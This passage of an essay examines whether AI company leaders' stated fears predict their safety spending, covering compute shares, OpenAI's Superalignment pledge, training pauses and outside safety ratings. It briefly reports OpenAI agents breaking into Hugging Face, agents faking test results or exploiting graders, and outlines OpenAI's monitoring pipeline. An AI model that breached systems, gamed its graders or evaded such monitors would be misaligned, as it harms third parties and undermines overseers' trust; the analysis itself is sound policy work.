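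However, Anthropic chose both the definition and the week. If a big training run had started on 13 July, the safety share would have fallen even if the company had cancelled no safety experiments. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. Still, the 6% figure is more believable because a company inventing a number to impress people would choose a higher one.

On 18 August 2026, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI described its new monitoring safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff,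 who are expected to stop the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

OpenAI estimated that its safety monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used for the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, which developers do during reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and receives rewards, and during testing. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. For Astra, a stronger model, the monitoring covers all inference with tools. A spokesperson said that the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

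The two percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't show that OpenAI spends more than three times as much on safety as Anthropic. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips, of which 400 serve customers and 600 do research and development. If it reports 6% by Anthropic's definition, it uses 36 chips for safety research. Suppose also that 100 of the 600 chips are running models that OpenAI's rules would require it to monitor, and that the monitors take up another 20. The developer could truthfully report either 6%, for the 36 chips used for safety research, or 20%, for the 20 chips used for monitoring.

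Some press coverage made this mistake. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the cost as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which would be 200 chips in this example rather than 20. The two companies also counted different activities. Anthropic counted research into making models safer, while OpenAI counted the running cost of monitoring its existing models, so it's impossible to tell from these figures which company invests more.

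A full breakdown would help measure safety investment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that developers could publish one every two weeks for an outside auditor to check, and includes a hypothetical example.

| Use of computing power | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Research and development that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 21% |
| Idle | 7% |
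| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |

If all of the "other" research is about safety, the company could say that safety research takes 4% of its computing power, or about 6% of its computing power for research and development. It could also include the classifiers and say that safety takes 8% of the total. All three figures would be accurate, and a company that wanted to look careful would presumably choose 8%.

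### Work that serves both safety and sales

Even with an agreed total, someone has to decide which projects count as safety. Suppose a company trains a coding agent to follow instructions, such as "don't touch the live database", more reliably. Customers will pay more for an agent that does as it is told. The training might also make the agent less likely to break out of a test environment or carry on after being told to stop. If this project uses 10% of the company's research computing power, and safety research with no commercial use takes another 6%, the company's safety share is 16% with the project and 6% without it. Counting half the project would make it 11%.

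Much alignment work also improves the product, which makes it hard to count as safety investment. In August, OpenAI said it was training models to be more honest about what they had done and to stop exploiting weaknesses in the way it grades them. An agent that fakes its test results could be dangerous if it were running a power station, and it is also a bad agent for ordinary coding work.

Anthropic left such work out of its 6%. Dean and Larsen would similarly count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. They want to verify a slowdown, so they worry most about companies disguising capabilities work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, make the same choice for the same reason. They would rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities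 work than miss real capabilities work, and they want a definition that still works when companies rename their projects. They accept that no definition can be exact because the boundary is too fuzzy.

The strict rule can be unfair to a chief executive who fears losing control of AI and spends heavily on making models follow instructions, because it would not count that spending. But it is probably the better rule for judging whether leaders act on their fears. If Mark Zuckerberg is right about what customers want, a company whose leader had no fear of catastrophe would still pay to make its models follow instructions, so research that nobody would buy is better evidence of worry.

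Dean and Larsen describe several ways companies could cheat even under a strict definition, such as moving capabilities research to computers outside the count. They propose having each company describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not classified as capabilities work, and they think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to mislead. If they mean six percentage points of all computing power, the error could be larger than the entire 4% that goes to other research in their example. Such an audit could catch a company breaking a limit on capabilities work, but it would be a poor way to rank companies by how much safety research they do.

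### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

The best-known promise about safety spending was a loosely worded commitment of computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, set up to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then the chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

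The team received far less, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn, a Fortune editor. It got its computing power through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was involved in the decisions. In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

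According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that the team had received only around 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. These readings differ greatly when a company is growing fast. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its supply every year, reaching 800 in the fourth. Setting aside 5% of the original amount each year would mean five units a year, or about 0.6% of the company's computing power by the fourth year. Even 20% of the original amount each year would have shrunk to 2.5% by then. Most people who read about the promise in 2023 probably imagined a much larger share.

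OpenAI disbanded the team with more than three years to go. Before that, on the most generous reading, a team that got 1–2% in its first year was still on schedule, because most of the computing power could have come later. OpenAI could still have kept its promise by giving the computing power to other safety researchers, but there is no public evidence that it did.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike. They wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model" and said they would emphasize testing models under development over theoretical work about future ones. They did not say how much computing power the team had received. When The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing". Altman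 told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which could cover a very wide range of work.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and former members of a disbanded team may well be bitter, but some spoke despite fearing for their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, which made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. Leike spoke under his own name and five of the sources supported his account, so it seems very likely that the team got much less than it expected. Most of the sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and then lost his influence after Altman returned, but one said the team had been short of chips from the start. If most of them are right, the budget depended partly on whether one senior believer still had influence.

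It is harder to tell how OpenAI's total safety spending changed, because a company can cut one team's computing power while spending more on testing elsewhere. Altman and Brockman described roughly that kind of shift. The only clear conclusion is that OpenAI didn't keep a specific public promise and that outsiders took ten months to find out.

### Delay

A delay can cost a developer more than any research team does, but it never appears in a budget. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour, and a significant number of jobs involving Astra were waiting for more secure computing environments.

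A two-week pause in training will delay a product's release by the full two weeks if the paused step was the slowest part of the project, but may not delay it at all if researchers were waiting for something else anyway. The pause also costs less if the chips can do other work in the meantime. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

Its reasons were mixed too. A company whose agents had attacked another company would have to repair its security whatever its leaders thought about the risk of extinction, but pausing the largest training run to gather evidence of alignment looks more like a choice.

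A company could also easily exaggerate a delay by announcing an ambitious date and taking credit for missing it. Dated internal plans would resolve this, including for the delays that Anthropic and Meta reported in the autumn, because an outside evaluator could use them to check whether the safety concern came before or after the new schedule.

### Scores from outside raters

Several organisations have tried to make up for the lack of spending figures by grading the companies. The most widely quoted grades come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then gives each company a letter grade in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and existential safety, and the overall grade is an average of these. The version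 described in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) has 33 indicators.

In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, were all around a D. No company got more than a D for existential safety, so higher grades in areas such as publishing information did much to raise Anthropic's and OpenAI's overall grades. For someone worried mainly about catastrophe, the separate grades are more useful than the average.

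Stelling and colleagues looked only at developers' safety frameworks. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between such a company and the median was widest in governance, where it would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many avoided committing to serious steps like pausing development by using phrases such as "may consider".

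Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which they warn may not match what the companies do. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it does a third of what it should. A developer with excellent internal auditors would score zero for them if its framework didn't mention them, while another could raise its score by describing auditors it hasn't hired. The scores also reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. They involve judgement, although the full reasoning for all 780 of them is public.

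A California law could make safety framework scores harder to interpret. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. That is a small sum for companies of this size, but their lawyers may still prefer vague promises, which are harder to break. A company could therefore score lower after making its framework vaguer, even if its safety practices hadn't changed.

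Raters who compare companies' promises would also have been impressed by OpenAI in the summer of 2023. It promised a fifth of its computing power to a named team over four years, which was more specific than most of what is in the frameworks today. Raters could not see the internal records of the team's requests for chips and the company's refusals.

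## Do leaders' stated views predict what their companies do?

No developer publishes enough about its safety spending for outsiders to compare it with its leader's statements, so the nearest substitute is an outside rating. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine companies in July on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The leaders of five of these companies have said enough about catastrophe to be roughly ranked by their stated views.

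Dario Amodei comes first because he has given the highest probability, 25%, and written the most about it. Elon Musk is next, with 10–20%. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis both signed the 2023 extinction statement but have given no usable number. Altman is slightly ahead because he once said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Mark Zuckerberg is last because he gave no number, did not sign and rejects an industry-wide slowdown. The rating ranks follow the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scores, published while Hassabis was still Google DeepMind's chief executive. The 2025 scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

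| Company | Leader | Rank by stated concern | Rank by outside rating | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 1 | 1 | 2.66 | 2.64 |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 2 | 5 | 0.65 | 1.23 |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | 4 | 3 | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 5 | 4 | 1.32 | 1.06 |

The scores are not safety certifications for particular models, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

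### Why five companies prove so little

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, take the gap between each company's two ranks, square the gaps and add them up. The gaps here are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the squares add up to 12. For *n* companies, the formula is:

*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared gaps) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

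For these five companies, the correlation is 1 − 72/120, or 0.4. Randomly shuffling the leaders would produce a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time. With five companies, a correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed. With seven, it would still have to be about 0.79 or higher.

The result also depends heavily on where Musk is ranked. He warned about AI years before most of the others and has talked specifically about human extinction, so someone could reasonably rank him first, and the correlation would then be zero. Someone else might rank him fourth because he founded an AI company about four months after calling for a pause, which would make the correlation 0.9.

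Adding more companies would help only if their leaders' views were known. The institute also rates DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, which both scored below xAI. If their leaders were the two least worried, in the same order as their scores, the correlation for all seven companies would rise to 0.79 and only just pass the test. If they were the two most worried, it would fall to about −0.46. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, hardly ever speaks in public, so nobody can say which case is closer to the truth.

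The separate grades for existential safety fit the leaders' statements a little better. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. The only companies above an F were the three whose leaders signed the extinction statement. Among the five companies in the table, that match would happen by chance one time in ten. But these three companies also had the strongest models, which attract more attention from governments and large customers. That attention could explain their better grades even if their leaders were not worried.

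### xAI and Meta

Without xAI, the two rankings would match perfectly. Musk has warned about AI since 2014, yet the institute gave xAI an F for existential safety, current harms and governance, and no grade above a D. Bias against Musk is an unlikely explanation, because he signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause.

xAI is also getting worse by this measure. Its score roughly halved in a year, while those of the other six companies in both editions rose. The institute has changed some of its indicators since 2025, but a new method would be unlikely to hurt only one company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition. Musk's warnings did not soften in that time, so his level of worry can't explain the fall. SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February might have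 contributed to it.

Musk may be exaggerating his fears, but he could also be sincere and have an unusual idea of what makes AI safe. Since founding xAI, he has argued that the safest AI would be curious and seek the truth. A leader who believed that might work hard on a model's honesty and put little effort into the frameworks, audits and reports that the institute grades. That could explain a low governance grade, but it's a poor explanation for an F on current harms. Musk also runs Tesla and the rest of SpaceX, so AI safety may get less of his attention than his interviews suggest. Cho and Hambrick's study of airlines suggests that a leader's attention matters.

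The case of xAI shows that a worried leader is not enough to make a company careful. Companies with worried leaders could still tend to be more careful than others, since one exception doesn't disprove a tendency.

Meta is the opposite case. Zuckerberg sounds the least worried of the five, but Meta scored twice as high as xAI and rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions. Its best grade was a C− for its safety framework, which California law requires large developers to publish anyway. Its F for existential safety is about what one would expect if Zuckerberg means what he says, because customers and lawsuits give a company more reason to fix ordinary failures than to prepare for extinction. Meta therefore does better than Zuckerberg's stated views would suggest, but only relative to a group whose top company got a C+.

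### Anthropic's change of policy in February

The five companies differ in age, owners and products, and any of these differences could explain their ratings. Following one company over time controls for whatever stays the same about it, such as its founders and legal form, but not for changes that affect every developer, such as the arrival of more powerful models.

Anthropic's conduct changed between July 2025 and July 2026, though its overall score hardly did. On 26 January, Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) described Amodei's new essay as a warning of an imminent danger of "civilization-level damage". In February, Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, weakening its promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic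 "dialed back" the language. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, went further, saying the new policy abandons Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The company gave a fuller argument in June, when Tom's Hardware reported that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who was in the lead. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in earlier years, when it still promised to pause. Because the company dropped that promise as its models approached the danger level, the promise was not much of a restraint.

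Amodei's January essay called a substantial slowdown untenable, and the new policy in February fits that view well. Judging only by how frightened he sounded, a reader would have predicted a stricter policy. Leaders' beliefs about whether a precaution would work may predict their behaviour better than their estimates of the danger.

Calvin and Amodei later argued about whether Anthropic's conduct matches its warnings. Calvin's evidence against the company included $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the weaker pause policy. In response, Amodei listed choices that he said had cost Anthropic a lot, including a delay to its Mythos model, very strict filters against biological weapons, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also said the computing deals were ordinary business.

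Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but thinks other considerations forced the company to act as it did in several of them. Both lists are mostly accurate, which makes it hard to judge a company by examples. A researcher would have to decide in advance which kinds of decision to count, and then count all of them.

### The speed-up and the delay

In September, Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, giving AI's faster progress as one of his two reasons. Outside evidence on Anthropic's own progress came two months later from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had sent a small team to work at Anthropic for 11 weeks from 12 August. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate.

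METR based part of this estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI itself. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica notes that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other developers' models, and that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

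Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on some important points. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR took no payment from Anthropic and that its staff had not expected much acceleration. Amodei was probably right about what was happening inside his own company.

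Anthropic's official documents were calmer in tone than Amodei's statements. In its public August risk report, the company estimated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the best estimate was just below two but the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review (2026), METR had found that the same section of the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that revealed little about the overall risk.

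A month after the August report, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He may have changed his mind, or the staff who wrote the report may have been more cautious about claims they would have to defend. Either way, someone predicting Anthropic's behaviour in August would have reached different conclusions from its chief executive's views than from its risk report.

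Most of the acceleration METR found came before Amodei's call to slow down, so it isn't proof that he ignored his own advice. Anthropic's later actions are a better test. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that this moved the start from November to January, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz reported that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

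The delay is small compared with the acceleration. Suppose all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, which greatly exaggerates the effect because most other work can continue. At twice its old speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, the company would still make what used to be 1.8 years of progress. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that even a year or two would not be nearly enough, and would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and development.

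Still, Anthropic had said in June that it would slow down only if its rivals verifiably did the same, and it attached no such condition to this delay. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

It's hard to say how much the delay cost. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for many reasons, but investors didn't punish the company. If investors liked the delay, it's weaker evidence of Amodei's sincerity than giving up six weeks would normally be.

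### OpenAI's pause in August

Altman sounds less alarmed than Amodei and has never given a probability of catastrophe, but OpenAI was the first of their two companies to stop some of its training. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

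The obvious explanation is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Immediately afterward, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way of running code, and checked each type of work before letting it resume. Almost any company would have done much the same, whatever its chief executive believed.

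However, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. The company had a second reason for caution, an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that Astra had played no part in the break-in.

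OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer this account, since following its own rules looks more responsible than reacting to an embarrassing accident. But the dates partly support it, because the restrictions on internet access came right after the break-in, while the decision to slow Astra came after new test results in August.

Altman has warned about superhuman AI since 2015, and his level of worry has hardly changed, so it can't by itself explain why the pause came in August 2026. It may have mattered earlier, though. OpenAI first published the framework in 2023, the year Altman signed the extinction statement. If leaders' fears helped produce the rule, they influenced Astra's development through it three years later, when people at the company may well have been focused on other things.

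The rule also left room for judgement. OpenAI acted within days of its new test results, on the grounds that it could not rule out a critical capability. Less worried managers could have asked for another month of tests or rewritten the framework. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said in July that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

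The decision to hold back the largest planned reinforcement learning run still looks most like a choice based on leaders' views, because OpenAI described its new approach as going beyond the current framework. But the break-in probably contributed to the decision too, by giving staff who already wanted a slower pace an example that nobody at the company could dismiss as theoretical.

Anthropic, by contrast, told reporters that week that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than a month later, Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them".

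### Do views, events or business decisions come first?

If leaders' views drive what companies do, a company should change course soon after its leader changes his mind, even when no incident or rule forces it to. Anthropic's November delay comes closest to this. It followed Amodei's change of mind by about two months, and by his account no incident at the company prompted it. The February policy also fits, because it matched what he had written in January about slowing down. But a chief executive who helps write both the essays and the policies can make them match. Amodei also gave the break-in at Hugging Face as one reason for changing his mind, so the delay may have been a response to an accident at another company.

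If leaders with very different views reacted the same way to similar accidents, and did little between accidents, that would be strong evidence that events matter more than leaders' views. The summer of 2026 may allow this comparison because, according to Axios, every major AI developer reported cyber incidents. OpenAI had by far the most serious publicly known incident, and it also paused the most work. To separate the effect of the incident from the effect of the leader, researchers would need to know how severe each company's incidents were and what each company stopped doing afterwards. If xAI and Anthropic had equally serious incidents and only Anthropic stopped work, that would be evidence that leaders' views matter.

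A leader may also decide what to do for business or practical reasons and supply the argument later. Dated internal documents would be the best evidence of this, but the public record contains two hints. In both cases, the company had begun to do something like what its leader then recommended to everyone else. METR's team started work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei publicly committed the company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI had already paused some of its training when Altman endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier in September.

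That order of events doesn't show that either leader was insincere, since a careful executive might try something privately before recommending it in public. There is also some evidence that Amodei does not simply say what suits the business. Axios reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted him to tone down his warnings, and he later published two essays calling for a slowdown.

Incidents and test results seem to be a much better explanation than Altman's views for when OpenAI paused. At Anthropic, Amodei's opinion on whether slowing down would help is a better guide to the company's decisions than the probability he gives for catastrophe, though this rests on two decisions in one year. Nobody who knew only how worried the five leaders sounded at the start of 2026 could have predicted that OpenAI would pause before Anthropic, or that xAI's rating would fall below Meta's.

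Anthropic's decision in January on whether to restart training could provide better evidence. If the company restarts on schedule, outsiders will learn little, because six weeks may have been enough to finish the security work. If it extends the delay while a competitor releases a stronger model, and the embedded evaluators confirm from its internal plans that safety was the reason, that would be much stronger evidence that a leader's beliefs can restrain a company.

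## Why do leaders with similar fears spend different amounts?

Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have given fairly similar estimates of the chance of catastrophe, 10–20% and 25%, yet xAI's score in the July 2026 AI Safety Index was about a quarter of Anthropic's. One of them may not mean what he says, but two sincere leaders with the same fear could also spend very different amounts, because the decision depends on who would bear the losses from a disaster and how well each leader thinks precautions work.

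### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a leader is choosing how much to spend on safety, *s*, in billions of dollars. The leader believes that without this spending there is a probability *p* of a disaster that would cause a loss *L*. The company itself would bear a share *a* of the loss. Spending lowers the probability, but each extra billion achieves less than the one before, and *k* measures how well the money works. A company that cared only about its own costs would want the lowest possible total of

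*s + a × p × L × exp(−k × s)*

The first term is the safety budget and the second is the expected loss that remains. Another dollar is worth spending as long as it removes more than a dollar of expected loss. At any level of spending, the next dollar removes *k × a × p × L × exp(−k × s)* dollars. Setting this equal to 1 gives the best budget:

*s = ln(k × a × p × L) ÷ k*

If *k × a × p × L* is below 1, even the first dollar removes less than a dollar of expected loss, so the company spends nothing.

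The table uses invented numbers and assumes a disaster would cost $1,000 billion. In most rows *k* is 0.5, so each $1 billion spent removes about 39% of the remaining risk.

| Believed chance of disaster | Share of loss the company bears | Risk removed by each $1 billion | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | All | 39% | $0 |
| 1% | All | 39% | $3.2 billion |
| 10% | All | 39% | $7.8 billion |
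| 10% | A tenth | 39% | $3.2 billion |
| 10% | All | 86% | $2.6 billion |
| 10% | All | 10% | $23 billion |
| 10% | All | 0.5% | $0 |

Safety spending doesn't rise in proportion to a leader's estimate of the risk. Raising the estimate from 1% to 10% adds $4.6 billion, and raising it from 10% to Amodei's 25% would add only another $1.8 billion.

A leader who sees a 10% chance of disaster, but whose company would bear only a tenth of the loss, spends $3.2 billion on safety. A leader who sees a 1% chance, and whose company would bear the full loss, spends the same amount. No one could distinguish the two by budget alone, but by their own estimates, the first accepts a remaining 2% chance of disaster and the second only 0.2%.

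Leaders with moderate confidence in safety work can spend more than those with high or low confidence. A leader who thinks each billion spent removes 10% of the risk spends far more than one who thinks it removes 86%, because the second needs much less money to make the risk small. A leader who thinks it removes only 0.5% spends nothing. A low budget could therefore come from a leader who thinks the problem is easy or one who thinks it is hopeless.

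### Who would bear the loss?

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so if one of its models did $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most 17.5% of the loss.

The share prospectus that Anthropic filed in October has a similar gap. Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), and warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it still says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public. The omission isn't surprising,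 since the law requires a prospectus in order to protect investors. But a board that used the document as its list of dangers would mainly consider the part of any loss that the company itself would bear.

Leaders also have reasons to spend on safety beyond their financial stake in the company. Extinction would kill them too, and a leader who cares about strangers may give full weight to those people's losses, regardless of what the company would have to pay. Don Blankenship apparently knew that a mine might explode and still put coal production first. A leader's concern for other people may therefore explain as much about safety spending as the leader's estimate of the danger.

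The model also leaves out competitors and the sales that some safety work brings in. It treats the leader's belief as fixed, although someone who has already decided to spend little may come to believe that the danger is small. It also assumes that a dollar spent on safety always costs the company exactly a dollar, which may be wrong for a company that is short of cash or about to miss a profit target.

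### Do companies under financial pressure have more accidents?

If each dollar spent on safety hurt the company as much as losing two dollars, the leader who puts the risk at 10% and the leader who puts it at 1% would each cut their safety budget by $1.4 billion, which is 18% of the more worried leader's budget and 43% of the other's. Financial pressure would then do the most damage where the leader was less worried. Research on financial pressure doesn't measure leaders' fears, so it can't test that prediction, but it can show whether pressure affects safety at all.

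*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, because a crash can also reduce profits in the year it happens. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year, or about 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. That estimate narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This is evidence against good management explaining both the profits and the safety, although airlines change managers over 30 years.

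Small airlines accounted for much of the effect. When Rose compared each airline with its own record, the same rise in margin went with about 19% fewer accidents at small airlines but had no clear effect at large ones. Regulators may have watched the large airlines more closely, or those airlines may have found it easier to borrow in a bad year.

Later research on 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. A shortage of money doesn't fully explain this pattern, because it should have made the airlines with much worse results the most dangerous. One possible explanation is that managers just short of a target have the most to gain from postponing maintenance, while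 managers far below it can't reach it that way.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found a similar pattern in workplace injuries. Companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries than companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured in the first group, compared with one in 27 at the other companies, according to OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is roughly 46 extra injuries. Companies in the first group also had heavier workloads and made unusual cuts to spending that managers can easily reduce.

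Private equity buyouts seem to point the other way. In a buyout, an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and hopes to sell it later at a profit. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injury rates fell by 11–15% after buyouts of listed US companies, compared with similar workplaces elsewhere. Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found violations less often, so the companies probably weren't just hiding injuries.

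New leaders are an unlikely explanation, because the improvement was smaller at companies that replaced their chief executive. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. Debt still seems to have done some harm, since injuries fell less after buyouts with more borrowing. Injuries fell more at companies that had many analysts and many frequent traders among their investors before the buyout. Cohn and colleagues suggest that leaving the stock market may have freed managers from short-term pressure, but they call this speculative.

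Analysts' effect on safety is also unclear. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found fewer injuries at companies with more analyst coverage. These companies were also more likely to put safety clauses in the chief executive's pay contract. Analysts may help when they ask about safety but may do harm when they set forecasts that managers can barely meet.

Owners can therefore improve or damage safety, and a company just short of a target may be more dangerous than one that is clearly failing. For an AI developer, the target might be a launch date or a rival's benchmark score rather than a profit forecast. Applying these findings to AI developers is an inference, since all of the evidence comes from airlines and ordinary workplaces.

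### The argument for staying at the frontier

Competition also affects a worried leader's spending in another way. According to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), Amodei and his co-founders built Anthropic on the argument that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful companies build it, so careful companies should be among those with the best models. They argued that a company at the frontier can hire the best safety researchers, and that governments take its advice seriously. It can also show that a safeguard is affordable, which encourages rivals to copy it. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

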